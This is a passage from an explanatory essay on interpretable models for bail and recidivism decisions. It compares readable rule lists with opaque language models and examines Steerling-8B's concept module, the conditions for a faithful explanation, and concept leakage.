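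All these language models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. But there may not be much room for improvement, because reoffending depends partly on what happens to people after their release. In another test, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that a language model's predictions added nothing to a table of facts about each defendant, and that those facts predicted little themselves.

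Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model exists that is equally accurate. A weaker rule would only require sellers to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This rule seems easy to justify for risk scores, since there is little evidence that opaque models do better and sellers are well placed to supply more.

### Facts that aren't in a table

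A rule list can't take the text of a case file as input, as the bail model does. Someone first has to transfer the facts to a form, with entries such as "missed court dates: 2", and any fact the form has no field for won't affect the rule list's result.

Text can also contain information that is missing from structured data. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) studied low-security correctional facilities that had few useful facts about their residents. Measures that a language model derived from the residents' written exchanges strongly predicted reoffending. Rudin's third premise is about structured data, so it doesn't cover such cases.

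A court could have a language model fill in a short form from the file, including any reason given for each missed court date, and then use a readable rule to make a recommendation from the form. The language model might still misread the file, but the defendant could check every entry against the documents. The form would leave some things out, and the judge would have to consider those herself.

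This division is close to how the justice tools described so far already work. RisCanvi and COMPAS, which score people's risk, are not large networks. INACIA and the Dutch verdict-writing pilot use language models, but not to score risk.

For images, Rudin describes neural networks with a last stage that people can read. Such a network identifies a sparrow by comparing the bird's head, throat and feathers with parts of training photographs, then adding up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. The network actually uses these comparisons to make its decision, although a reader still can't see why it treats two patches of feathers as similar.

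### A language model with a readable last stage

Madsen and colleagues apply a similar idea to text. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters, most of them in a transformer that nobody can read. Between the transformer and the output they insert a concept module, which rewrites each activation as a sum of three parts. The score for any token is then:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

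The known concepts are 33,732 topics, tones and other categories with plain English names. Language models produced the names by tagging millions of documents and grouping the tags. The model also learns roughly three times as many unknown concepts, which have no names. The remainder is whatever neither kind of concept captures.

Suppose a model of this kind gives "detain" a score of 3.6, made up like this:

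| Part | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| Court attendance (known) | 1.8 |
| Housing (known) | 0.6 |
| Unknown concepts | 0.9 |
| Remainder | 0.3 |

Removing "housing" at this stage lowers the score by exactly 0.6, because the last step only adds. This satisfies agreement, the first of Madsen and colleagues' two conditions for a faithful explanation. Agreement means that the explanation must correctly predict what happens when someone changes the thing it mentions.

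Their second condition, validity, is that training prepared the model for that kind of change. Steerling-8B meets this condition when someone blanks out a word, because it was trained on text with blanks.

Validity also mattered for concepts. Late in the main training, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model towards chosen concepts by adding them to its activations. About a third of the rarer concepts never became active, however strongly they were added. The researchers thought this happened because the training hadn't included such changes, so they added a phase afterwards that did.

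Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing. Any shortfall could come from its readable design or from less training, so Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the module. Over a thousandfold range of computing, they found a small difference in how performance improved, and no sign that the module reduced performance more at larger scales. The developer ran these tests on its own design, and the largest model tested is about a ninth the size of the bail model.

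About 88% of Steerling-8B's scores come from concepts, but that figure includes unknown concepts. In the invented example, concepts supply 92% of the score, but named concepts supply only 67%. A defendant could learn that a third of the score for detaining him has no description.

### Is a readable part a reason?

A named concept is useful only if the name is right. Madsen and colleagues had eight people rate how well names for 34 concepts matched words typical of the texts where each concept occurs. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the names suit the texts, but it doesn't establish that the model uses each concept only for what its name describes.

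Madsen and colleagues call the opposite case concept leakage, and give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. In a bail model, "housing" might carry information about poverty. The contribution of 0.6 would still be correct, but the defendant would contest the wrong thing. He also couldn't see why the transformer had activated "housing" so strongly, because the readable stage begins after that.

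Short rule lists avoid both problems, but they can still fail to justify a decision. The CORELS list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested. The explanation "You are 19 and male" is faithful, complete and easy to understand, but it would be a poor justification for jailing him. One of the first scoring systems, which the criminologist Ernest Burgess published in 1928, added points to a person's predicted risk of violating parole for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant".

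Readable models make it easier to enforce some of the requirements that a reason should meet. Singh and Castillo restricted their scores so that progress in rehabilitation can never raise a prisoner's risk. The small network, which counted a fixed address against one defendant, would have failed that requirement. But their 78 scores mostly agree on the result while weighting the same facts very differently, so two prisons using different scores could give the same man the same risk level for different stated reasons.

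A bad reason is at least easier to find in a short scoring system than in a large model. A lawyer who reads "recent immigrant: 1 point" can object before the court uses the system on anyone. If a large language model gave the same fact the same weight, she would have to think of testing for it before she could object.
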